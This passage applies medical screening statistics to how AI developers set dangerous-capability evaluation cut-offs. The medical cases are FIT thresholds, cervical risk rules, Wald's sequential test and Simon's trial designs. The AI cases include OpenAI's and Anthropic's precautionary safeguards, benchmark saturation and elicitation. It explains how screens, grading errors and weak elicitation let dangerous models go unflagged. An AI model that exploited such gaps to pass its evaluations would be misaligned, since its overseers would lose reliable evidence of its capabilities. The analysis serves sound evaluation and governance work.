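The other cut-offs needed some modelling, because the programme did not offer a colonoscopy to people below 100. A cut-off of 200 would also have left some cancers unfound, only some of which would have emerged within two years. To estimate how many, Njor and colleagues compared people on either side of the real cut-off. The programme found 18.04 cancers per 1,000 tests just above it, while 6.35 per 1,000 emerged within two years just below it. They applied this ratio, 2.8, at every cut-off, so the calculation adds only one miss for every 2.8 cancers that a higher cut-off would leave unfound. Raising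 the cut-off from 100 to 200 therefore lowers the estimated sensitivity by about 5 points, but screening would find 12% fewer cancers.

Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs used* by studying 7,398 people in Germany who all had a colonoscopy regardless of their stool test result. They calculated how the cut-offs used in 30 countries would have performed on this same group. The study's weakness is that only 54 participants had cancer. The table compares the two studies.

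| Cut-off (micrograms per gram) | Sensitivity, Denmark | Specificity, Denmark | Sensitivity, Germany | Specificity, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Denmark) or 8.5 (Germany) | 89.5% | 82.7% | 98.1% | 86.3% |
| 20 | 81.9% | 93.7% | 88.9% | 94.3% |
| 40 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 81.5% | 96.8% |
| 80 | 69.4% | 97.5% | 75.9% | 98.3% |
| 120 | 63.3% | 98.2% | 55.6% | 98.9% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different brands of test and the German specificity figure excludes people with advanced precancerous growths. But in all the studies, specificity hardly changes between 40 and 120, while sensitivity drops a long way.

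Countries have chosen cut-offs across this range. The Flemish region of Belgium used 8.5, England used 120, and 20 of the 30 countries used cut-offs between 10 and 30. Ola and colleagues estimated that, per 100,000 people screened, the Flemish cut-off would miss 13 of 700 cancers and require 17,598 colonoscopies, while the English cut-off would miss 311 and require 2,636.

Those figures work out at 26 colonoscopies per cancer found in Flanders and 7 in England. The right figure for choosing a cut-off is the number of extra colonoscopies per extra cancer found, because the averages make a lower cut-off look more efficient than it is. Moving from the English cut-off to the Flemish one adds 14,962 colonoscopies and finds 298 more cancers, or one for every 50. In Denmark, the average at 45 ng/ml was 24 colonoscopies per cancer, but each extra cancer found by lowering the cut-off from 100 to 45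 would have taken roughly 60 to 70.

### England's move from 120 to 80

England's cut-off was high because the country doesn't have enough people to do colonoscopies. *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018), a paper for the official advisory body, the UK National Screening Committee, proposed lowering the cut-off as far as possible, down to 20 micrograms per gram. Modelling at the University of Sheffield had found this the most cost-effective approach. The programme would start at a manageable cut-off and lower it over time.

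In January 2026 the health service announced that it would lower the cut-off from 120 to 80, starting in February and covering the whole country by March 2028. According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers with more sensitive*, the change will mean 35% more screening colonoscopies and is expected to find about 600 more cancers early each year, an increase of around 11%, and 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps. Cancer Research UK's *Quality improvements and future optimisation of bowel cancer screening* reports that the committee still regards 20 as the optimum, so England's cut-off in 2028 will be four times the one recommended ten years earlier.

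Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, modelled the options for the government:

| Cut-off (micrograms per gram) | Positive tests a year | Follow-up procedures a year | Cancers found by screening a year | Bowel perforations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 132,955 | 6,292 | 86 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 180,945 | 6,955 | 117 |
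| 40 | 232,652 | 301,629 | 10,763 | 195 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 510,382 | 12,088 | 329 |

The estimates of cancers are less certain than they look. The programme didn't follow up people who scored below 120, so Whyte and Sun estimated the number of cancers in that group from an earlier pilot that had investigated lower scores. The pilot found 44 cancers at or above 60, 40 at or above 100 and 36 at or above 150. They interpolated to get 42 for a cut-off of 80 and 38 for 120, and the expected 11% increase is the difference between those two numbers. In the German sample, the same change would have found 41 cancers instead of 30, an increase of more than a third, though these counts are also small.

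The pilot data also don't support 80 as the best cut-off on medical grounds. Lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 finds one more cancer for every 56 extra positives, and lowering it further to 40 would find one for every 24. A good test should show the opposite, with each reduction finding fewer cancers per extra positive than the one before. The pilot differs because 21 of its 73 cancers fell between 40 and 60, which may be chance.

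The case for a cutoff of 80 is that the service can probably staff the clinics it requires. The UK National Screening Committee explains in *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026) that the rollout is gradual so that centres can recruit people and keep waiting times acceptable. The same colonoscopy clinics also see patients with symptoms and those who need monitoring after earlier growths. The Dutch researchers van Rossum, van Rijn and colleagues similarly suggested 75 ng/ml for programmes with enough capacity and up to 200 ng/ml for those without, in *Cutoff value determines the performance of a semi-quantitative immunochemical faecal occult blood* (2009).

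### Referring at a stated risk

American cervical screening guidelines set the threshold for expert testing as a level of risk instead of a test score. Screening can combine a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, with a smear test for abnormal cells. The expert test is colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. *2019 ASCCP Risk-Based Management Consensus Guidelines for Abnormal Cervical Cancer Screening Tests* (Perkins, Guido et al., 2020) recommends colposcopy for anyone whose immediate risk of severe precancer or cancer is 4.0% or more, whatever combination of results and history produced that figure.

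The same result can therefore lead to different decisions. Someone with a positive HPV test, a slightly abnormal smear and no known screening history has a risk of about 4.2%, and goes for colposcopy. If the same person had a negative HPV test in the past five years or so, the risk is about 2%, and the advice is to test again in a year. At a risk of 25% or more, doctors may offer treatment without waiting for a biopsy, and at 60% this is the preferred option in the guidelines.

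The guideline group based the 4% threshold largely on existing practice. Doctors already referred patients with certain mild abnormalities, whose risk turned out to be just over 4%, and did not refer a much larger group whose risk was lower. *2019 ASCCP Risk-Based Management Consensus Guidelines* (Cheung, Egemen and colleagues, 2020) reports that for every million people screened, 40,784 would go for colposcopy, which would find 3,614 cases of severe precancer or cancer. A later test would have to find the other 958 cases, including 90 cancers. Cheung and colleagues call the choice a value judgement for the United States and warn that other countries may reasonably choose differently.

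Stating the referral threshold as a risk makes that judgement visible. Referring patients at a 4% risk means accepting up to 24 needless colposcopies to find one case, and anyone who thinks 10 or 100 would be the right number can argue for it. A risk threshold also lasts longer than a score threshold because it can stay the same when the tests change. ASCCP, the professional society behind the guidelines, has since added more detailed HPV tests but kept the risk levels agreed in 2019.

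### How AI developers choose their cut-offs

AI developers have no comparable curve to choose a score from. OpenAI fixes its indicative thresholds before testing, which at least stops anyone from moving them after seeing the scores. METR bases its cut-offs on the leading models of early 2024, much as medical laboratories call a blood result abnormal when it falls outside the range seen in healthy people. Such a range can be used to estimate how often harmless cases will be flagged, but not how many dangerous cases will be missed.

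A developer could also set the cut-off at human experts' score on ProtocolQA, the test about laboratory protocols, and refer any model that matches it. The model o1-preview scored about six points lower, so it would not have been sent to expert testing. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on the score at which a model starts to be useful to a beginner, and nobody has shown that this score is close to the experts'.

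Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor METR's template gives a target sensitivity or a ratio for weighing missed dangerous models against false alarms. Medicine often doesn't state a ratio either, as England and the 4% rule show, but outsiders can work out the ratio a health service has accepted because the accuracy figures are public. To do the same for an AI screen, they would need to know how many dangerous models score below the cut-off. Denmark's curve was based on 2,547 cancers, whereas Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level in cybersecurity.

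A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort a developer puts into getting the model to perform well. A model that scores 55 with a plain prompt might score 70 with better tools, so a cut-off means little unless the developer also specifies how much elicitation it will do. When better elicitation brings more models up to the cut-off, the developer will be tempted to raise the cut-off to keep referrals steady. It should do so only if it has evidence that the additional models are harmless, since some may be dangerous models that the old method missed.

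AI benchmarks go out of date quickly. If a developer took the cervical approach and committed to calling in experts above, say, a 2% risk, it could replace its benchmarks without reopening the argument about how cautious to be. The risk estimate could also include evidence that a single score leaves out. Special training on biological data would raise the estimate, and a recent thorough examination of a very similar model would lower it, much as a recent negative HPV test lowers a patient's estimated risk.

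But the cervical risks come from the records of more than 1.5 million patients, so a doctor can look them up. An AI developer would have to rely on its own staff's judgement, and staff who want to avoid a delay could persuade themselves that the risk is 1%. A fixed score is cruder but harder to dispute. The developer would do better to use both, and refer a model that reaches either the score or the stated risk.

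### When nobody agrees on the cost of a miss

The rule for the best cut-off needs a cost for a miss, which for a dangerous AI model could be almost anything. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, in line with the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework covers, and an expert test costs $1 million, so that one invented unit is worth $20,000. What remains is the chance that a missed model actually leads to a catastrophe:

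- At 1 in 10,000, a miss costs 1,000 units. The developer should refer above a probability of about 8%, so the best cut-off in the table is 60.
- At 1 in 1,000, a miss costs 10,000 units. The developer should refer above about 0.8%, and the best cut-off is 40.
- At 1 in 100, a miss costs 100,000 units. The developer should refer above about 0.08%, and every case should go to the experts.

Reasonable people disagree about this chance by more than a factor of a hundred. They may still agree on a cut-off, because each cut-off is best for a range of costs. In the invented example, a cut-off of 40 is the best of the four if a miss costs between about 2,900 and 18,800 units. A developer could publish that range and ask critics whether they think the true cost lies outside it, which is easier to settle than the exact cost.

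If missing a dangerous model costs 100,000 units, near the top of the range, the developer could skip expert testing for the lowest scorers only if fewer than about 1 in 1,200 of them were dangerous. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to give about 3,600 low-scoring models a perfect expert test and find none dangerous. No developer will have that many models, so a developer that believes a miss is this costly can't justify using the screen to decide which models get expert testing, whatever the cut-off.

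The choice of cut-off also depends on who bears the harm. A developer pays for its own expert tests and safeguards, but if one of its models helps somebody to release a pathogen, other people suffer nearly all of the harm. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the invented 5,000 units. Honest arithmetic based on its own losses would then lead it to refer models above 16% instead of 1.7%, so it would choose a cut-off of 60, although 40 is better for everyone together. If it would bear only a twentieth, it would choose 80, and the screen would miss four dangerous cases in ten.

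A public health service has less of this problem, because it pays for treating the cancers it misses as well as for the colonoscopies. NHS England expects the lower cut-off to save £32 million a year once it is fully in place. The optimum of 20 also came from a committee that doesn't run the clinics. AI developers could copy that arrangement fairly easily by letting an outside body decide how heavily to weigh a miss, even if they still chose the cut-off themselves.

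### Low cut-offs and the experts' time

There is a good case for setting low cut-offs in AI, because the harm from a miss may be hundreds or thousands of times the cost of an expert test, and a model's score is only a lower bound on what it can do. A low cut-off also lets experts examine some models with mediocre scores.

The argument against a lower, more cautious cut-off is that experts' time is limited. Suppose the invented developer can pay for only 27 full expert tests per 100 cases. At a cut-off of 60, it has 27 cases to examine and catches 8.1 of the 10 dangerous ones. At 40, the experts have to divide the same hours among 55 cases, so each case gets about half the time. If that lowers the expert test's sensitivity from 0.90 to below about 0.83, the developer will catch fewer dangerous cases than at 60. A drop of that size seems quite likely for tests that depend on patiently eliciting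 a model's capabilities.

When experts are scarce, the true cost of a referral is the value of the work they would otherwise have done, such as attacking a new model's safeguards or building a better screen. If that work is worth more than about 105 units per test, roughly twice the 50 that the developer pays, cases scoring between 40 and 59 are no longer worth referring, and the cut-off should return to 60. A shortage of experts is a legitimate reason for a high cut-off, but it is also a reason to train more of them, and a developer that cites a shortage year after year should have to show what it is doing to address it.

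A cheaper remedy is to treat borderline scores separately. Under the cervical guidelines, for example, people whose risk is just under 4% come back in a year. The invented developer could keep its cut-off at 60, give a second, different cheap screen to the roughly 28 cases in every 100 that score between 40 and 59, and refer those that test positive. If the second screen is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the experts see about 33 cases instead of 55, and the total cost falls to about 8,630 units, lower than for any single cut-off in the table. If the second screen catches only half of the dangerous cases in that band, the total cost is about 10,050 units, slightly more than with a cut-off of 40, but the developer still needs far fewer experts.

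Whatever a developer chooses, it could publish both the cut-off it uses and the one it would use if it had enough experts, as the UK in effect does. England uses 80 but would use 20 if it had enough colonoscopists, so anyone can estimate how many cancers are missed because of the shortage.

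## Deciding when to skip the cheap screen

A cut-off matters only for cases worth screening. If a developer is almost sure that a model is harmless or that it is dangerous, a score on the cheap screen is unlikely to change what the developer does next. Doctors also have to decide whether to test a patient, and since 1980 they have had a way to calculate when a test is worth doing.

### The testing and test-treatment thresholds

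Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when the patient probably has something else, because malaria can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these two examples to show how the harm and benefit of a treatment determine how sure a doctor needs to be. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) quantifies that judgement with two probabilities of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test makes sense only between the two, where its result determines whether to treat.

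Write G for the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H for the harm of treating someone who doesn't, and T for the cost of the test, including any harm it does. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas equivalent to these:

- Testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × G]
- Test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × G]

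At the lower threshold, the doctor would leave the patient untreated without the test, so the test helps by finding people who are ill and does harm through false positives. At the upper threshold, the doctor would treat without the test, so it helps by sparing healthy people treatment and does harm by missing people who are ill.

Suppose the invented developer has only the cheap screen, and a positive result leads directly to safeguards. The developer gains 5,000 units from needed safeguards, loses 500 on unneeded ones and spends 1 on the screen. The testing threshold is 101 ÷ 4,600, or 2.2%, and the test-treatment threshold is 399 ÷ 900, or 44%. The invented prior of 10% is well inside that range.

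Without a test, the developer should add safeguards if the probability is above 500 ÷ 5,500, or 9.1%. The screen is most valuable at that point because the developer would otherwise have no reason to prefer one decision to the other. There it is worth about 317 units per case. For tuberculosis in Rwanda, the equivalent break-even probability is 12%, according to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*. The disease is serious and contagious and the treatment is relatively safe, so doctors can accept treating several healthy people for each patient who needs it. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* puts the lower threshold at 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and uses it to identify patients who might not need a full chest-pain work-up.

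Both thresholds fall as the loss from a miss grows. At 50,000 units per miss, the invented screen's range is 0.2% to 7.4%. A developer with a 10% prior, which is above that range, and no other test should put safeguards on every model without screening.

### Going straight to the experts

A developer with an expert test can also skip the screen by sending every case to the experts. The table shows the same reasoning applied to each testing plan, with a miss set at 5,000 units.

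| Testing plan (invented figures) | Neither test nor add safeguards below | Add safeguards without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen alone | 2.2% | 44% |
| Expert test alone | 1.7% | 44% |
| Screen as gate, errors independent | 0.4% | 33% |
| Either test positive, errors independent | 3.2% | 86% |
| Either test positive, both miss the same cases | 3.5% | 40% |

At the 10% prior, using the screen as a gate has a slightly lower expected loss than expert-testing every model. Above about 12%, expert-testing every model is better, because the gate keeps too many dangerous models from reaching the expert test. A developer whose new models are becoming more dangerous may therefore need to drop the screen long before it should stop testing. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests miss the same dangerous models, the gate has the lower expected loss at any prior.

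The last two rows differ only in how strongly two negative results indicate that a model is safe. Testing is worthwhile even for a model that is probably dangerous if the tests fail for different reasons, but if they share a weakness, such as poor elicitation, the developer should add safeguards at a much lower probability of danger. Doubts about the tests are therefore a reason for more precaution.

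### Safeguards without proof

For an AI developer, treating without testing means applying safeguards to a model before anyone has shown that it is over the capability threshold. Developers have done this several times since 2025, though in the main cases they had tested the model and were still unsure. The decision then depends on the break-even probability with no further test, which is only 9.1% in the invented example, so a developer can be right to add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless.

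On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did this without "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

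The test results were mixed. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that needed wide reading, and it answered four. An earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5, but SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the system. They thought that it could save people with laboratory experience days of research, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI soon gave gpt-5-thinking the same classification, in almost the same words. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* reports that Anthropic could not rule out the level of biological help that calls for its ASL-3 safeguards (AI Safety Level 3), so it applied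 them.

The second OpenAI case came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and the first to pass all three of the company's automated tests, which cover professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 12 of 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI regards passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, partly because the simulated networks have no active defenders. The model solved none of the more realistic multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular tested it on.

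OpenAI was less cautious here than the word "precautionary" suggests. A model that failed any one of the three tests could be left out of the High classification, as earlier models had been. If each test had a sensitivity of 0.90 and their errors were independent (invented figures), requiring all three would catch 73% of truly High models. OpenAI's reviewers also consider other evidence, which may catch some of the models the tests miss.

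Precautionary labels are easy to mistake for findings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, but OpenAI said in the system card that it could not be certain the model had reached that level. If researchers later count such models as confirmed dangerous cases, they will overestimate how often the screen was right.

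Astra is the only one of these cases in which a suspicion became a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It immediately tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules, and extended monitoring to all agentic uses of the model, including training. Three days later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

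The testing that followed took 25 days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on these than the previous model and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through both. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

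In Pauker and Kassirer's model, a doctor stops investigating once the probability of disease is high enough to justify treatment. OpenAI added the safeguards but kept testing, since a developer can usually study an AI model while restricting it. Astra's result justified the precaution, but one confirmed suspicion can't show how often such suspicions are right.

### When every new model passes

A test saturates when models score so high that it no longer separates them. If every new frontier model reaches the cut-off, dangerous or not, the screen has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A positive result then doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous, so the screen isn't worth even 1 unit, whatever that probability is. Raising the cut-off can help only while scores still vary, and no cut-off will separate the models once most of them score close to 100%.

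This can happen within months. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* notes that o1-preview came close to the human experts' score on correcting laboratory instructions two months after the test came out in July 2024.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the company's automated autonomy tests, so they "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in gu-log, *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). Anthropic released the model under ASL-3, the level below ASL-4 in its policy at the time.

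According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic replaced the screen mainly with a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The staff knew the work and had used the model, so they could offer more than a multiple-choice test. But 16 people are a small sample, and they work for the company that wanted to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

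In biology, Anthropic now runs expensive tests alongside cheap ones. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported automated evaluations, expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, says the company's new policy relies less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but according to the summary this took judgement calls because the model saturated many of the tests.

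The expert evidence is also becoming harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was under its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A month later, Anthropic set the protections for Claude Opus 5 partly by concluding that it posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Any mistake about Mythos 5 therefore applies to both models. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that the autonomy tests were still fully saturated and that he saw no sign of anyone fixing them.

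### Where the cheap screen still works

A test that is too easy for the strongest models can still sort weaker ones. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was below the company's threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A small model trained on biological data is also a good candidate for such a test. Its developer may have little idea beforehand whether the training made it dangerous, and its score could plausibly fall on either side of the cut-off.

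Saturation also varies between areas of risk. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all the cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI could still use cheap tests to rule out High capability in AI research for it. It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each area whether to keep the screen.

A harder test can restore some of the lost discrimination. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA into short-answer ones, and in February 2026 all the models it compared still scored below the median expert's 42%. But OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so a below-expert score on the harder test was not enough to clear a model.

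### What precaution costs

Safeguards inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and it initially limited the most advanced uses to a small group of testers. Anthropic's biological safeguards sent users of Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model for a range of questions that Mowshowitz found "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security that followed the Hugging Face break-in and the first suspicions about Astra brought "great cost and delays" to its own research.

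These costs can also discourage developers from admitting a suspicion. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

Defenders of precaution reply that the alternative is worse. Boaz Barak of OpenAI accepted that nobody could be sure ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, praised OpenAI's decision to apply the safeguards as an example for other developers. The invented figures also favour precaution, since they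 treat a miss as ten times as bad as unneeded safeguards, and for a biological weapon the real ratio could be far higher.

That reply doesn't address the other half of the objection, that precaution can postpone learning the truth. Once the safeguards are in place, an expensive study may not change how the developer handles the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being over the threshold and already has safeguards. Even a perfect study would have only a 40% chance of showing that the safeguards are unnecessary and saving the 500 units, so it is worth at most 200 units, and a laboratory trial could easily cost more. But if the result also settled the question for nine other similar models, the study would be worth up to 2,000 units. A developer that considers one model at a time will therefore do too few of these studies.

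Something like this may have happened in biology. In February 2026, nearly seven months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High and carrying the safeguards over from one to the next. With Astra, it had an answer in less than a month. When a developer makes a precautionary classification, it could avoid open-ended suspicion by publishing a date for the deciding expert test and keeping the safeguards on until the result is in.

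## Deciding how many attempts to run before stopping

A developer that has scheduled an expert test still has to decide how many attempts to run. This affects the result, because an AI model can fail a task nine times and succeed on the tenth. Factory inspectors and cancer researchers face a similar problem, and since the 1940s statisticians have designed tests for them in which the early results determine whether to continue. These designs can save a lot of testing, but the developer may stop just before a dangerous model would have succeeded.

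### Double sampling in factories

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, worked out a procedure for the Bell telephone system, which bought and made parts in large batches called lots. An inspector examines a random sample from the lot and compares the number of defective parts with two limits, one lower and one higher:

- at or below the lower limit, accept the lot
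- above the higher limit, reject it
- in between, draw a second sample, and accept the lot only if the total from both samples is no more than the higher limit

Rejecting a lot here means inspecting every remaining part and replacing the bad ones, so wrongly rejecting a good lot wastes only labour. Double sampling usually required over 10% less inspection than a single sample that gives the same protection, and sometimes as much as 50% less. The savings were largest for big lots with few defects. Dodge and Romig warned that the cost of interrupting work to draw a second sample could cancel out these savings.

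In one of their examples, the lot has 1,000 parts, 5% of them defective, and the limits are 1 and 7. The plan wrongly accepts 10% of such lots, 5.8% on the first sample and 4.2% after the second. More than half of these errors therefore happen on the first sample, when the inspector has the least evidence.

The second cheap screen for borderline scores, suggested earlier for the hypothetical developer, is a form of double sampling. The developer clears low scores, refers high ones and screens borderline ones again.

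Two of Dodge and Romig's assumptions fit AI testing badly. They assumed that an inspector who examines a defective part always notices the defect, whereas a model that fails a task once may still be able to do it. They also assumed that the buyer could tolerate a few bad parts. They thought sampling might be unsuitable where a property was vital and inspecting every part was feasible. Whether a model has a dangerous capability is vital, but nobody can test a model on every possible task, so AI developers have to sample anyway.

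### Wald's sequential test

An evaluator can also check the results after every attempt instead of just once. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides in advance what risk of each kind of error is acceptable.

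Suppose a harmless model succeeds at some task in 5% of attempts and a dangerous one in 25% (invented figures). After each attempt, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the results so far at a 25% rate divided by their probability at 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79. Write α for the acceptable false positive rate and β for the acceptable false negative rate. The evaluator stops when the ratio reaches either boundary:

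- Call the model dangerous if the ratio is at least (1 − β) / α
- Clear the model if the ratio is at most β / (1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 1%, the boundaries are 19.8 and 0.0105. If the first two attempts succeed, the ratio is 25, and the evaluator stops and calls the model dangerous. It takes 20 straight failures to clear the model, which bring the ratio down to 0.0089. Each success offsets nearly seven failures, so the evaluator needs 27 failures to clear a model that has succeeded once.

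A test with the same error limits but a fixed number of attempts would need 49. Wald's test needs about 31 on average if the true rate is 5%, and about 16 if it is 25%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer attempts on average at either true rate.

The test has no maximum length, and it tends to run longest for models whose true success rate is about 13%, between the 5% and 25% it compares. A more serious problem for AI is that it compares only two rates. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time, and Wald's test will then clear it, because 1% is closer to 5% than to 25%. Clearing it is right if a 1% success rate is harmless, but otherwise the developer chose the wrong rates to compare, and the test's 1% false negative rate gives no protection.

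### Two-stage drug trials

In a phase II cancer trial, doctors give a new drug to a small number of patients to see whether it shrinks enough tumours to justify a larger study. Gehan (1961), in *The determination of the number of patients required*, proposed dropping the drug if nobody in the first group responds, and otherwise recruiting a second group to estimate how well it works. The first group usually has 14 patients. If the drug works in 20% of people, the chance that none of the 14 responds and doctors wrongly drop it is 0.8^14, or about 4.4%.

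That first stage misses few useful drugs, but it doesn't remove many useless ones. *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (Simon, 1989) points out that a drug that works in only 5% of people has a 51% chance of producing at least one response among 14 patients.

Simon instead looked for the design that treats the fewest patients, on average, when the drug is poor. To distinguish a response rate of 10% from one of 30%, with at most 5% false positives and 20% false negatives, his design starts with 10 patients. The trial stops if at most one of them responds. Otherwise doctors treat 19 more and reject the drug if at most 5 of the 29 respond. A drug with a 10% response rate has a 74% chance of stopping at the first stage, so the trial treats 15.0 patients on average.

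Most of the false negatives also happen at the first stage. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of at most one response among 10 patients is 0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or 14.9%. The early stop accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points allowed. The complete design has a false negative rate of 19.5%, so the second stage adds only 4.6 points. Even a perfect second stage could not reduce the total below 14.9%, just as a perfect expert test can't recover cases that the initial screen missed.

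Simon also listed minimax designs, which have the smallest possible maximum number of patients. The table compares both types with the design of a real trial, *Phase II study of everolimus for recurrent or progressive pediatric ependymoma*, which tested a drug for a childhood brain tumour.

| Design (10% against 30% response) | Stop early if | Good drugs lost at the first stage | Poor drugs stopped at the first stage | Average patients for a poor drug | Maximum patients |
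|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, fewest patients on average | at most 1 of 10 respond | 14.9% | 74% | 15.0 | 29 |
| Simon, minimax | at most 1 of 15 respond | 3.5% | 55% | 19.5 | 25 |
| Everolimus trial | none of 11 respond | 2.0% | 31% | 15.8 | 18 |

The everolimus trial could use so few patients because it allowed a 10% false positive rate instead of 5%. All three designs allow a 20% false negative rate, but they reject very different shares of good drugs at the first stage.

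An AI developer has less reason than a cancer researcher to stop early after failures. Simon minimised the number of patients who receive a poor drug because those patients might have had a better treatment. Another failed attempt at an automated test uses only time and computing power. Uplift trials are more like drug trials, because each participant can serve as a novice only once.

The error rates also need to change. Simon considered it worse to reject a good drug than to pass a poor one, yet he noted that researchers rarely set the false negative rate below the false positive rate, because doing so would require too many patients. Missing one good drug in five may be tolerable when there are others to try, but one dangerous model in five is far too many to miss. A developer should normally set the false negative rate well below the false positive rate, as in the example of Wald's test.

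Simon's designs never stop a trial early for good results, because doctors usually want to learn how well the drug works and for how long. AI developers have a similar reason to keep testing after a success, and they can add safeguards in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### When no attempt succeeds

Evaluators often test a model on a dangerous task and see no successes. The more attempts they run, the smaller the success rates they can rule out. If the true success rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a good chance of at least one success.

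| True success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is roughly 3 divided by the success rate per attempt. By the same reasoning, 20 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

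Running this many attempts can be expensive. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that a single task in some tests of AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. At $200 an attempt, 299 attempts would cost about $60,000. A large developer could afford that for one task on one model, but not for every task on every model.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises every success. If the grading software catches only half of them, the developer needs 598 attempts instead of 299. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found serious grading errors in an earlier version of the same work. Software marked the free-text answers in one part of the test by comparing strings of characters. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong, Cacioli counted 83 that were correct but written differently from the answer key, while a stricter independent regrading found 73.

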